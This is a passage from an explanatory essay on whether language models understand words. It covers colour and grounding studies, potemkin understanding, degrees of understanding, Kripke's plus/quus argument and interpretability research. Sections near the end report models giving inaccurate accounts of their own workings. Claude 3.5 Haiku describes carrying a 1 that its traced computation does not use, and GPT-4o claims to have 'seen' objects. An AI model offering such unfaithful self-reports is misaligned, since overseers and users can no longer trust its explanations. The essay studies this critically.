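Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the vectors for colour words in models trained only on text with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The two agreed better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from six sensory domains, including colours, musical pitches and tastes. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six domains, and the colour ratings reproduced the colour circle.

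Some of this information reaches a model as colour codes, which few people learn from. Web pages use these codes to specify amounts of red, green and blue light, so their text includes something close to measurements. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* finds that GPT-4's ratings of how closely colours go with concepts correlate strongly with people's ratings, and attributes this to patterns in both language and the colour information on the web.

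In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helped one object do its job but not the other. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefited from them.

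The average correlation with the answers of a reference group of sighted people was 0.72 for other sighted people and 0.59 for blind people. GPT-4's answers had an average correlation of about 0.5 with those of either sighted or blind people. For differences within pairs alone, GPT-4's answers agreed with blind people's (0.60) but not reliably with sighted people's (0.23). Perhaps GPT-4 and blind people both rely more on what an object is for, while sighted people also remember objects they have seen.

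Participants' explanations support the same conclusion. A sighted participant said the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 gave a reason like the blind participant's for the book, but it began its explanation for the manual with "Most I've seen". Its explanations clearly copy the way sighted people talk, so they are weak evidence of how it reached its answers.

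Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text, whereas Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained on both vision and language. OpenAI has published few details of how it trained GPT-4, so the result may not show what a model can learn from text alone.

Models also make different mistakes from blind people. GPT-4 correctly identifies aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink, which many sighted people can't do. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) found that smaller models sometimes give green as the colour of bananas. People rarely write that a banana is yellow, but they do mention it when one is green. Hauptman and colleagues note that blind people don't seem to be misled in this way. So blind people often know how colours work without knowing what colour a particular thing is. A large model has memorised the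 colours of things, but it may or may not have learned how colours work.

### From feelings to feet

Colour is only one part of what people know about things through their bodies. In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of more than 4,000 words. Some ratings were non-sensory, such as how pleasant a thing is. Others were sensory, such as how strongly people experience it through sight or smell, or motor, such as how much they use their hands or feet with it. Models agreed with people most on the non-sensory ratings, less on the sensory ones and least on the motor ones.

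Models trained on images as well as text agreed better with people on features related to vision. This suggests that missing input explains part of the gap, though such models can also differ from text-only ones in other ways. Marjieh and colleagues, by contrast, found no particular improvement in GPT-4's visual judgements. An early version of Xu's paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), suggests that access to only some of the senses might be enough for a system to form human-like concepts.

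Newer models do well when researchers ask about these features directly. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions such as colour, touch and emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated limit of 0.89 for agreement among people. Larger models did better.

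The researchers also asked the models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract words, and sorted the answers into four types: sensory or motor, emotional, social, and purely verbal. They then compared the types of answer that models and people gave for the same words. The best correlation was only 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models did no better. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. Part of this difference may be stylistic, since developers train chatbots to write in a certain way. But the result still suggests that models can report how people connect words with experience without making much use of those connections themselves.

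### A very pink party

Metaphors are a good test because a speaker can use a colour in a new way. *Statistical or Embodied?* (2025), by Douglas Guilbeault, Lisa Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, compared people with normal colour vision, colour-blind people, painters and ChatGPT. Participants assigned colours to abstract words such as "physics", and interpreted familiar metaphors such as "on red alert" and new ones such as USC Chan's example of "a very pink party".

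Colour-blind people gave much the same answers as people with normal colour vision. ChatGPT's associations were consistent across attempts but differed considerably from people's. It could explain a pink party by saying that people associate pink with happiness and kindness. It had more trouble explaining a meeting that made someone burgundy, and reversing its own associations, as in "the opposite of green". Painters were the most likely to draw on bodily experience to make sense of new metaphors.

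This is some evidence that working with colours helps people use colour words in new ways, but painters may also think and talk about colour more than other people do. And if ordinary people interpret new metaphors less well than painters, that hardly shows that they don't understand "burgundy". ChatGPT's difficulties don't show that it lacks understanding either, although its failure to reverse its own associations is harder to reconcile with understanding. The version in the study also predates the leading models of 2026.

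Colour-blind people have some experience of colour, so their success doesn't show what language can do alone. People born blind are a stricter test, and they pick up even quite strange associations with colour. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

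### One missing sense or all of them?

The studies of blind people are a good starting point for the symmetry reply. They show that a person can understand a word without the sense through which most people learn what it refers to. It doesn't follow that someone could understand words without any senses, since a person who lacks one sense may still rely on the others.

Blind people touch things, hear them, move around and talk to others about what they are doing. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that milk is white and grass is green, and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. Kelli had presumably drunk milk and walked on grass, and she could touch her own eyes. She learned the colour words by connecting them with things she already knew. Harnad would expect this, since he thinks we can learn new words from descriptions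 once we have learned enough other words through our senses.

The animal study fits this too. Blind and sighted people agreed well about animals' shape, which blind people know through touch, and poorly about their colour, which only sight can detect. Locke predicted such a difference, because he thought a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour. Similarly, someone who has never touched a hippo can understand that it has four legs if they have handled a dog and a toy cow. Kim and colleagues prefer the explanation that an animal's kind is a better guide to its shape than to its colour, but they say they can't fully rule out Locke's.

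Touch also affects what blind people know about ordinary objects. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) asked blind and sighted people to convey words by gesture. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large to handle, but equally often for handheld objects. For "banana", both groups might mime peeling one. Blind people who are unsure what colour a banana is can still peel it, smell it and ask for one.

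People who lose both sight and hearing still have other connections to the world. Helen Keller lost both at 19 months old. By her own account, she grasped that things have names when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. She learned the word through touch, from someone who was paying attention to the same thing.

Defenders can reply that "red" becomes an abstract word for people who can't see it. *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (Young, 2019) describes research in which sighted people's brains represented "red" and "justice" in different regions, whereas blind people's brains represented both in the region for abstract concepts. We all understand words like "justice" without seeing or touching what they refer to, so perhaps a model could learn every word the way a blind person learns "red". But people also connect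 "justice" with anger, relief and memories of being treated unfairly, and Chlapanis and colleagues found that models used these connections too little.

Defenders have better evidence in the models' performance than in the analogy to blind people. Models recover the colour circle, give the right colour for an axolotl and make sensible estimates for fairy tale books, which shows directly how much text contains about the visible world. But they are trained on far more text than any person could read, and Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about why things have their colours or only draws on stored examples. Questions about the imaginary island would test this better than questions about bananas, provided that researchers invent new objects, since the original ones are in the published study and may now be in training data.

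Models also trained on pictures don't fit the comparison with blind people very well. They can pick out the red apple in a photograph, which a person born blind can't do, but they have never held an apple. For these models, the question is whether pictures and text can replace handling things and living among people who talk about them, rather than what someone can learn about red without seeing it.

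## The rhyme scheme: correct definitions, wrong applications, and degrees of understanding

A blind person who can define "red" can't sort red socks from green ones, for an obvious reason. Language models also sometimes fail to apply terms they can define, but the reason is often less obvious. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It answered correctly that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", so "about" would have rhymed, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered correctly that it doesn't.

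The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

### Why exams work for people

Teachers can't check every use a student might make of a concept, so they ask a few questions and infer the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku.

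They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every f in F_h,

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

Suppose people only ever have three ideas of a haiku: the correct one, the 5-8-5 one, and "any poem with three lines". You can test them with a single 5-8-5 poem, because only someone with the correct idea will reject it. But a model might reject that poem and still accept a 5-6-5 poem, so it would pass the test with an idea of a haiku that no person has. Exams written for people are therefore valid tests of models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

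To find out whether they do, the researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as analogy and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested how well the models used the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Wrong answers, all models | Range across models |
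|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme? | about 28% | 24% to 33% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 40% | 29% to 52% |

Guessing would get half of the classification questions wrong. The paper doubles the error rate for that task, to 55%, so that 100% means no better than guessing.

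Another test measured how often models' answers were inconsistent. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it was an example. The judgment contradicted the original answer about 11% of the time overall. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but less than 2% for o3-mini, a model that reasons in steps before answering.

In a broader test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. The reasoning models had no clear advantage here. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers, but then marked its answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues count every such disagreement as a misunderstanding of the concept, because either the answer or the grade must be mistaken. That standard would also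 count a person who had only misread the question.

### Definitions that people cannot use

The researchers did not test whether people who can define a concept also understand it. They write that they "have faith" that someone who can clearly define a haiku has understood it. On the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions for an exam without being able to apply them. Its author also wishes the study had human results for comparison, but guesses that people would do better than the models.

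This objection seems right. A student can recite the definition of a limit in calculus but be unable to find one, so people can also have potemkin understanding in the ordinary sense of the phrase. The paper's terms rule this out only because it defines a keystone as something that no person with a misunderstanding could answer correctly.

The student is still not a good match for GPT-4o. Most people who recite a definition they can't use are missing some piece of knowledge, such as what one of its words means. GPT-4o correctly identified which lines should rhyme and that "out" and "soft" don't, but it didn't combine the two. It may have matched the wrong lines, since "soft" shares a vowel with "frost" and "lost", which ended the other two lines. A person in a hurry might do that too, but we can't say how often without human results.

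### Newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 still have gaps of this kind, although the evidence comes from different tests. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how consistent ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were in their answers about 491 concepts, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect consistency). The models averaged 0.89 when asked to give a valid example of a concept and then judge it. They did much worse when asked to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer and then solve it, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on this task.

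Self-consistency, however, is a doubtful sign of understanding. The more consistent models were also more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified, even after the researchers controlled for the models' scores on a medical exam. Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that a model that habitually answers yes could also look consistent. GPT-4o agreed with itself almost perfectly on several of their tests, although it had contradicted itself more than any other model tested in 2025.

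Some errors even result from knowing a concept well. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gives models definitions with deliberate mistakes. One definition should say that backup parts stay switched off until a main part fails, but the altered version says only that they stay off until a failure occurs. GPT-5.2 accepted this version after putting the missing words back in its written reasoning, so it evidently knew what the backup parts were for. People who know a subject make the same slip when they proofread.

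### How does a zip work?

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested whether people understand how things work as well as they think they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like on a seven-point scale, then rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation before giving a final rating.

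Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the illusion in children and in experts.

One explanation is that people confuse being able to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that the question "How does this work?" is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who asks it while connecting a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not a lecture on radio waves. Another possible cause is that people feel they know whatever they could easily look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that AI will make this worse, including among scientists.

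Rozenblit and Keil's participants could use a zip but couldn't explain it, which is the opposite of GPT-4o's failure to use a rhyme scheme it could explain. Defenders of machines can use these experiments to argue that people's understanding is also partly a facade, but a better human parallel for GPT-4o is a student who can recite the definition of a limit but can't apply it.

The illusion matters more when comparing how well models and people recognize the limits of their knowledge. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) discusses models that diagnose a problem correctly and then choose a poor remedy. Doctors can also identify diseases they can't treat, but a skilled doctor knows this and refers the patient to someone else, whereas the model gives no warning. This is a fair description of a skilled doctor, but Rozenblit and Keil's participants were more like the model,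 since they didn't notice the limits of their knowledge until they had to write an explanation.

### When does a failure count?

A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, while one who doesn't may pass by cheating. Psychologists and linguists therefore distinguish competence, what someone can do in ideal conditions, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in 1965. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should respect it when they compare people and machines, for example by giving each a version of the task that suits its limitations.

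Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, think that when researchers test people, they consider both that someone might pass without having the ability and that someone might have the ability but fail for some other reason. With models, they readily suspect the first but rarely consider the second.

You can test a model's grammar by asking it which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by checking which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the probability test, because it doesn't require them to make an explicit judgement about a sentence. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) finds the same gap across many languages. In the languages with the most training text, the gap shrank from about 23 percentage points to 4 as models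 got larger.

In another case, researchers reported that people handled sentences with several clauses nested inside one another better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

It isn't always clear which demands are irrelevant. In one puzzle, ABC becomes ABE and you have to change MNO in the same way. Some models matched people on such puzzles, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models couldn't really reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version also requires counting along the new alphabet, something the models did badly without tools. People have to keep count too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

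With enough ingenuity, one could excuse any failure this way, so Millière and Rathkopf require that the extra demand actually worsens performance and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. Researchers can check the first condition by removing the demand. If GPT-4o found a rhyme once it could try several words and check each one, its earlier failure would be little evidence about whether it understands ABAB. If it still chose words like "soft", the extra demand would not explain the failure.

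Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine's method must be inferior if it differs from ours. A model with a general method for adding would be competent at addition even if no person adds that way, whereas a model that had only memorised a huge table of sums would not.

We should hold people and machines to the same standards of evidence, but the same mistake can be evidence of different things in each. If a person completes the poem with "soft", she most likely doesn't know what ABAB means. That explanation is much less likely for GPT-4o, because we have seen it define the scheme correctly and judge whether the two words rhyme.

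### From the child to the specialist

A toddler understands "bread" well enough to ask for some. A ten-year-old knows that it contains flour and goes mouldy, a baker can tell when the dough is ready, and a food chemist can explain how gluten traps gas. These examples suggest the continuum argument, which holds that understanding comes in degrees.

1. People's understanding ranges from slight to deep, and there is no sharp point at which it begins.
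2. A person's place in this range depends on what she can do, such as answer questions, explain, draw conclusions and handle new cases.
3. Language models can do many of these things, and do some of them better than most people.
4. So language models belong somewhere in the same range, and differ from people only in degree.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends something like the first step. A seven-year-old who learns that people descended from apes has the details wrong, since people and today's apes descended from a common ancestor. But she understands more about evolution than a classmate who thinks people have always existed. Elgin concludes that understanding comes in degrees and can include falsehoods, which later learning corrects. If she is right, a few wrong answers don't show that a model understands nothing.

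Searle's critics told him that understanding has degrees and kinds, and that whether something understands is sometimes a matter for decision. He answered "of course, of course". He wrote that he understood stories in English well, stories in French less well, stories in German even less well, and stories in Chinese not at all. But he said that he needed only the clear cases, such as his car and his adding machine, which understand nothing. He thought we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open only because tools extend our own purposes. He held that a computer's understanding "is zero", rather than partial like his understanding of German.

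Searle is right that a property can come in degrees without everything having some of it. Drunkenness comes in degrees, but a sober person isn't even slightly drunk. This holds even when the property has no sharp starting point. No exact moment separates day from night, yet midnight is clearly night. So the first step alone doesn't show that language models understand to any degree.

The rest of the dispute is easier to see in a simple formula,

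U = g × a,

where U is how much something understands and a is how much relevant ability it has. The other term, g, is 1 if the thing has whatever makes such abilities count as understanding, and 0 if it doesn't. People all have g = 1, so differences in their understanding come from a. Searle's claim is that g = 0 for computers, and then U is zero however large a becomes.

Searle's examples don't support this claim, because cars and adding machines have hardly any of the relevant abilities. We would agree that they understand nothing even if g didn't exist. He needs a separate argument for the claim. The Chinese Room shows at most that running a program isn't enough to make g equal 1.

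Searle's opponents need a separate argument too. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) says that the leading models no longer rely only on shallow shortcuts, and that it is hard to maintain that they don't understand language at all. This is persuasive against critics who think the models' abilities are fake, but Searle could accept that the abilities are real. To answer him, a defender must argue either that understanding is just having the right kind of abilities or that models have whatever else it requires.

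### Abilities that come apart

Even if Searle is wrong, the continuum argument assumes that understanding is a single quantity. The philosopher Alison Hills offers a more detailed account of understanding why something is so. Applied to a loaf that is dense because the dough rose too briefly, her account says that a baker who understands why can do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation;
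2. explain the reason in her own words;
3. conclude from the short rise that the loaf will be dense;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, for example about dough that has risen for too long;
5. name the short rise as the reason when she sees the dense loaf;
6. give the right reason in a similar case, such as a loaf that collapsed.

A person might have only some of these abilities. A student who has memorised one explanation, for example, may manage the fifth but not the sixth. Chatbots can often do all six in writing. But the list is mostly about reasoning in words, and *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) points out that understanding can also be tacit. A baker may feel that the dough needs another ten minutes without being able to say how she knows.

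Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested in 2023 that different problems may suit different modes of understanding. Large statistical models would have an advantage on problems that require huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people on problems with little data but strong causes to discover.

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what goes on inside a model.

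Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that occurred in response to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in different words and languages. The pattern was strongest only when the bridge was mentioned or shown. It also affected what Claude wrote. When the researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

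State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco. It can also track changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board.

Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with one rule. The main example is a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap round at 113, so that 55 + 71 made 13. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%, because it had developed a general method and was discarding what it had memorised.

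A model can have a good method without relying on it. Beckmann and Queloz call a model's parallel mechanisms a "motley mix" because they range from general rules to rote memory. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway makes all sports more likely, while another responds to the name and favours basketball. Researchers have also found a mechanism that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but it can be outweighed by others that respond to whether the premises are believable.

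Another study separated the mechanisms a model uses for many inputs from those it uses for only a few. Removing the rarely used mechanisms made the model worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but left most of its logical reasoning intact.

This may explain results like the one with the poem. If one mechanism produces the definition, another picks the next word and a third judges rhymes, they may not agree. People also rely on conflicting shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can override theirs in favour of a general principle. They conclude that a model's success gives us less reason to trust it on the next question than a person's success would. Models that check their work in writing may narrow this difference, as o3-mini's low rate of contradiction suggests.

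### A profile for three bakers

Here are some invented scores out of 10 for understanding bread.

| Ability | Six-year-old | Master baker | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State facts about bread | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Explain why a loaf went wrong | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Judge dough by touch and smell | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Help to make a loaf by hand | 4 | 10 | 0 |

To put all three on one scale, we have to decide how much each ability counts. If they count equally, the baker scores 9.25, the model 4 and the child 2.5. If each of the two practical abilities counts four times as much as each of the others, the baker scores 9.7, the child 3.1 and the model 1.6. The child now ranks above the model, although their abilities are the same as before.

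The baker stays ahead of the child whatever weights we choose, because she is better at everything in the table. Human abilities tend to grow together, which is why it seems natural to arrange people on a line from child to specialist, and why we can learn so much about a person from a few exam questions. A language model can have one of these abilities and lack another, so neither a good definition nor a bad rhyme is a reliable guide to the rest.

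Models also differ in this way. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) has models infer the rules of unfamiliar physical worlds and write them up as an organised set. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials and GPT-5.5 passed two. Claude organised its rules well every time but got some of their content wrong in two trials. GPT-5.5 got the content right every time but produced a bloated or badly connected set in three. Five trials per model is weak evidence of which is better at physics, and ranking them by total passes would hide that they failed at different things.

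## Adding two numbers: what makes it true that anyone means plus?

When a teacher marks a pupil's sums, she assumes that the pupil means something definite by "plus" and that the answers are evidence of what it is. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke set out an argument, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings, that no fact about the pupil makes this assumption true. If the argument is sound, it is awkward for critics who say that people's words have a definite meaning of their own and a machine's do not.

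### 68 + 57

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Everyone has some limit of this kind, and Kripke picked a low one for convenience. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that you should have said 5. She agrees that 125 is the sum of the two numbers, but suggests that you have never used "plus" for addition. You have always used it for a function she calls "quus":

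x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

All your past answers fit both functions, so they can't show which one you meant.

Kripke calls the suggestion wild and has no doubt that it is false, but if so, some fact must make it false. The sceptic lets you cite any fact about your behaviour or your inner life, and she grants that you remember everything perfectly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that she is asking whether there was any fact about what you meant, not how you know it. The fact you cite has to pick out plus rather than quus, and it has to show why 125 is the answer you ought to give, not just the one you happen to give.

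You might say you learned a rule. To add two numbers, you count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" you may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting for small heaps and gives 5 for larger ones. If you explain "count" by a further rule, she can reinterpret that rule too.

A disposition is a more promising candidate. You were disposed to say 125 before anyone asked, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. One of Kripke's three objections is that your dispositions are finite, because some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. A function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits your dispositions perfectly. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break in infinitely many places, including Alpha Centauri, where it will never go. According to the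 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Paul Boghossian found a flaw in the comparison. The glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same glass, but you would need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. You would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that doesn't give you the potential to be world champion.

Another objection is that people can be disposed to make mistakes. Smith always answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19 because she forgets to carry the 1. If she means whatever function fits her answers, then she means one for which 28 is correct, and she has made no mistake. Kripke's last objection is that a disposition is only a fact about what you will say, whereas meaning plus has consequences for what you should say.

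Kripke considers whether meaning plus could have a special feeling, and asks how you could work out from a feeling, even a headache that came whenever you thought of the plus sign, what to answer to 68 + 57. Finally, you could say that meaning plus is a basic fact that we can't explain in other terms. Kripke allows that this may be impossible to refute, but calls it desperate, because it leaves unexplained how a finite mind could be in a state that settles infinitely many answers. Many philosophers have accepted this view anyway, but it doesn't help much in a dispute about machines, because it gives us no way to work out who or what means plus.

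W. V. Quine had raised a similar doubt about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because whoever points at a rabbit also points at its parts. She could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but only after deciding how to translate "same". Quine concluded that conflicting translations could fit everything the speakers ever do, and that no fact would make one of them right. He considered only behaviour, whereas Kripke's sceptic also lets you use what you find in your own mind.

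### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers can look inside a language model much more thoroughly than you can look inside yourself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "36+59=" to 95. They built a stand-in for the model out of features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, and tracked which features activated which others. They then tested their conclusions by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

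They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

Haiku also uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. The journal *Polymer* published its 36th volume in 1995, and the feature is active when Haiku has to give that year in a citation, since 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

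When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the features behind its answer in that conversation were the same as before, and those paths don't carry a 1 from one column to the next. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add in whatever way training happened to produce.

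Their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captures a small part of what the model does. So Haiku might also carry a 1 somewhere they didn't see. Others have looked for a carry in other models, but haven't found one that affects the answer as a carry should. *MIB* (2025), a set of tests for methods of this kind, seemed at first to locate one in a Llama model. But in those test problems the carry always changed together with the tens digit of the answer, and the result disappeared once the researchers separated the two. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, could read the carry from the internal states of a small model, Olmo 3, using probes like those in the Othello experiments. But when Dalton changed the states that seemed to hold the carry, the model's answer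 changed as a different carry would require in at most 12.5% of 64 test cases, and a second method never succeeded.

Dalton also studied what happens when the model writes out its working before it answers. After the last stage of training, hiding the lines about carrying changed the model's later predictions more than hiding random lines did. So "I carried the 1" may be roughly true of a model that has just worked through the columns in writing, but false of one that answers at once and explains itself afterwards.

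### People who explain what they did not do

People also confidently give reasons that have nothing to do with why they acted, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, citing the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They cited the knit or the feel of the fabric. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

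Split-brain patients provide an even clearer case. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of their brains to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw only to the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene only to the right half. From a set of pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. The left half, which controls speech, had not seen the snow. Without hesitating, he explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

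*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a language model's explanation of its own answer in similar terms. The model gives the answer first, then produces the explanation from it in a separate computation, which may not draw on whatever led to the answer.

The comparison is less favourable to models for arithmetic. Someone who has just added 36 and 59 can usually tell you whether she added in columns or added 60 and took away 1. But if you ask her how she got 15 from 6 and 9, she will probably say that she just knows. People can report steps that they went through one at a time, but Haiku produced 95 without writing down any steps, so its answer is more like the part of the sum that people can't explain. Even then, a person admits that she can't explain that part, whereas Haiku supplied a method.

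*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can report their own states. Lindsey added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything that could have given the concept away. In another test, Lindsey made it look as if the model had replied "bread" where the word didn't fit. The model normally called this an accident, but it accepted the word as its own if Lindsey had also planted the pattern for bread in its earlier activity. Its account of what it had intended therefore depended partly on its earlier states, whereas the split-brain patient's explanation had no such connection to what had moved his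 left hand.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model might detect that something is unusual without detecting that anyone has altered its internal states. They tested four other models and added cases where a prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported an injection in those cases too. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that inducing a pain-like state changed how models behaved, but that they hardly ever reported the state more often than in control conditions. After training, though, a model could name the state without error.

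In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) also got better reports through training. They taught several models to describe what the features inside one Llama model respond to, and the Llama model described its own features better than a larger model did. But an earlier version of the Llama model did just as well, so the advantage may come from similarity between the models rather than self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations are more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models that gave the same answer. Models evidently have some access to their own states, but it is patchy and depends on training.

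None of this settles what anyone means by "plus". People can mean addition whether they count on their fingers, use an abacus or misdescribe their own method. Haiku's false report is therefore a poor reason to deny that it was adding, though it is a reason to distrust its explanations.

### Does the mechanism settle it?

Even if researchers had traced every step of a model's arithmetic and could predict its answer to any sum, they would not have found the fact that Kripke's sceptic asked for, according to an argument Kripke gave in lectures in 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reports the argument from a transcript. Any real machine has limited memory and eventually breaks down. A function called "nultiplication" gives the product of two numbers unless one of them is at least N, where N exceeds the number of particles in the visible universe, in which case it gives 0. A pocket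 calculator's behaviour fits multiplication and nultiplication equally well.

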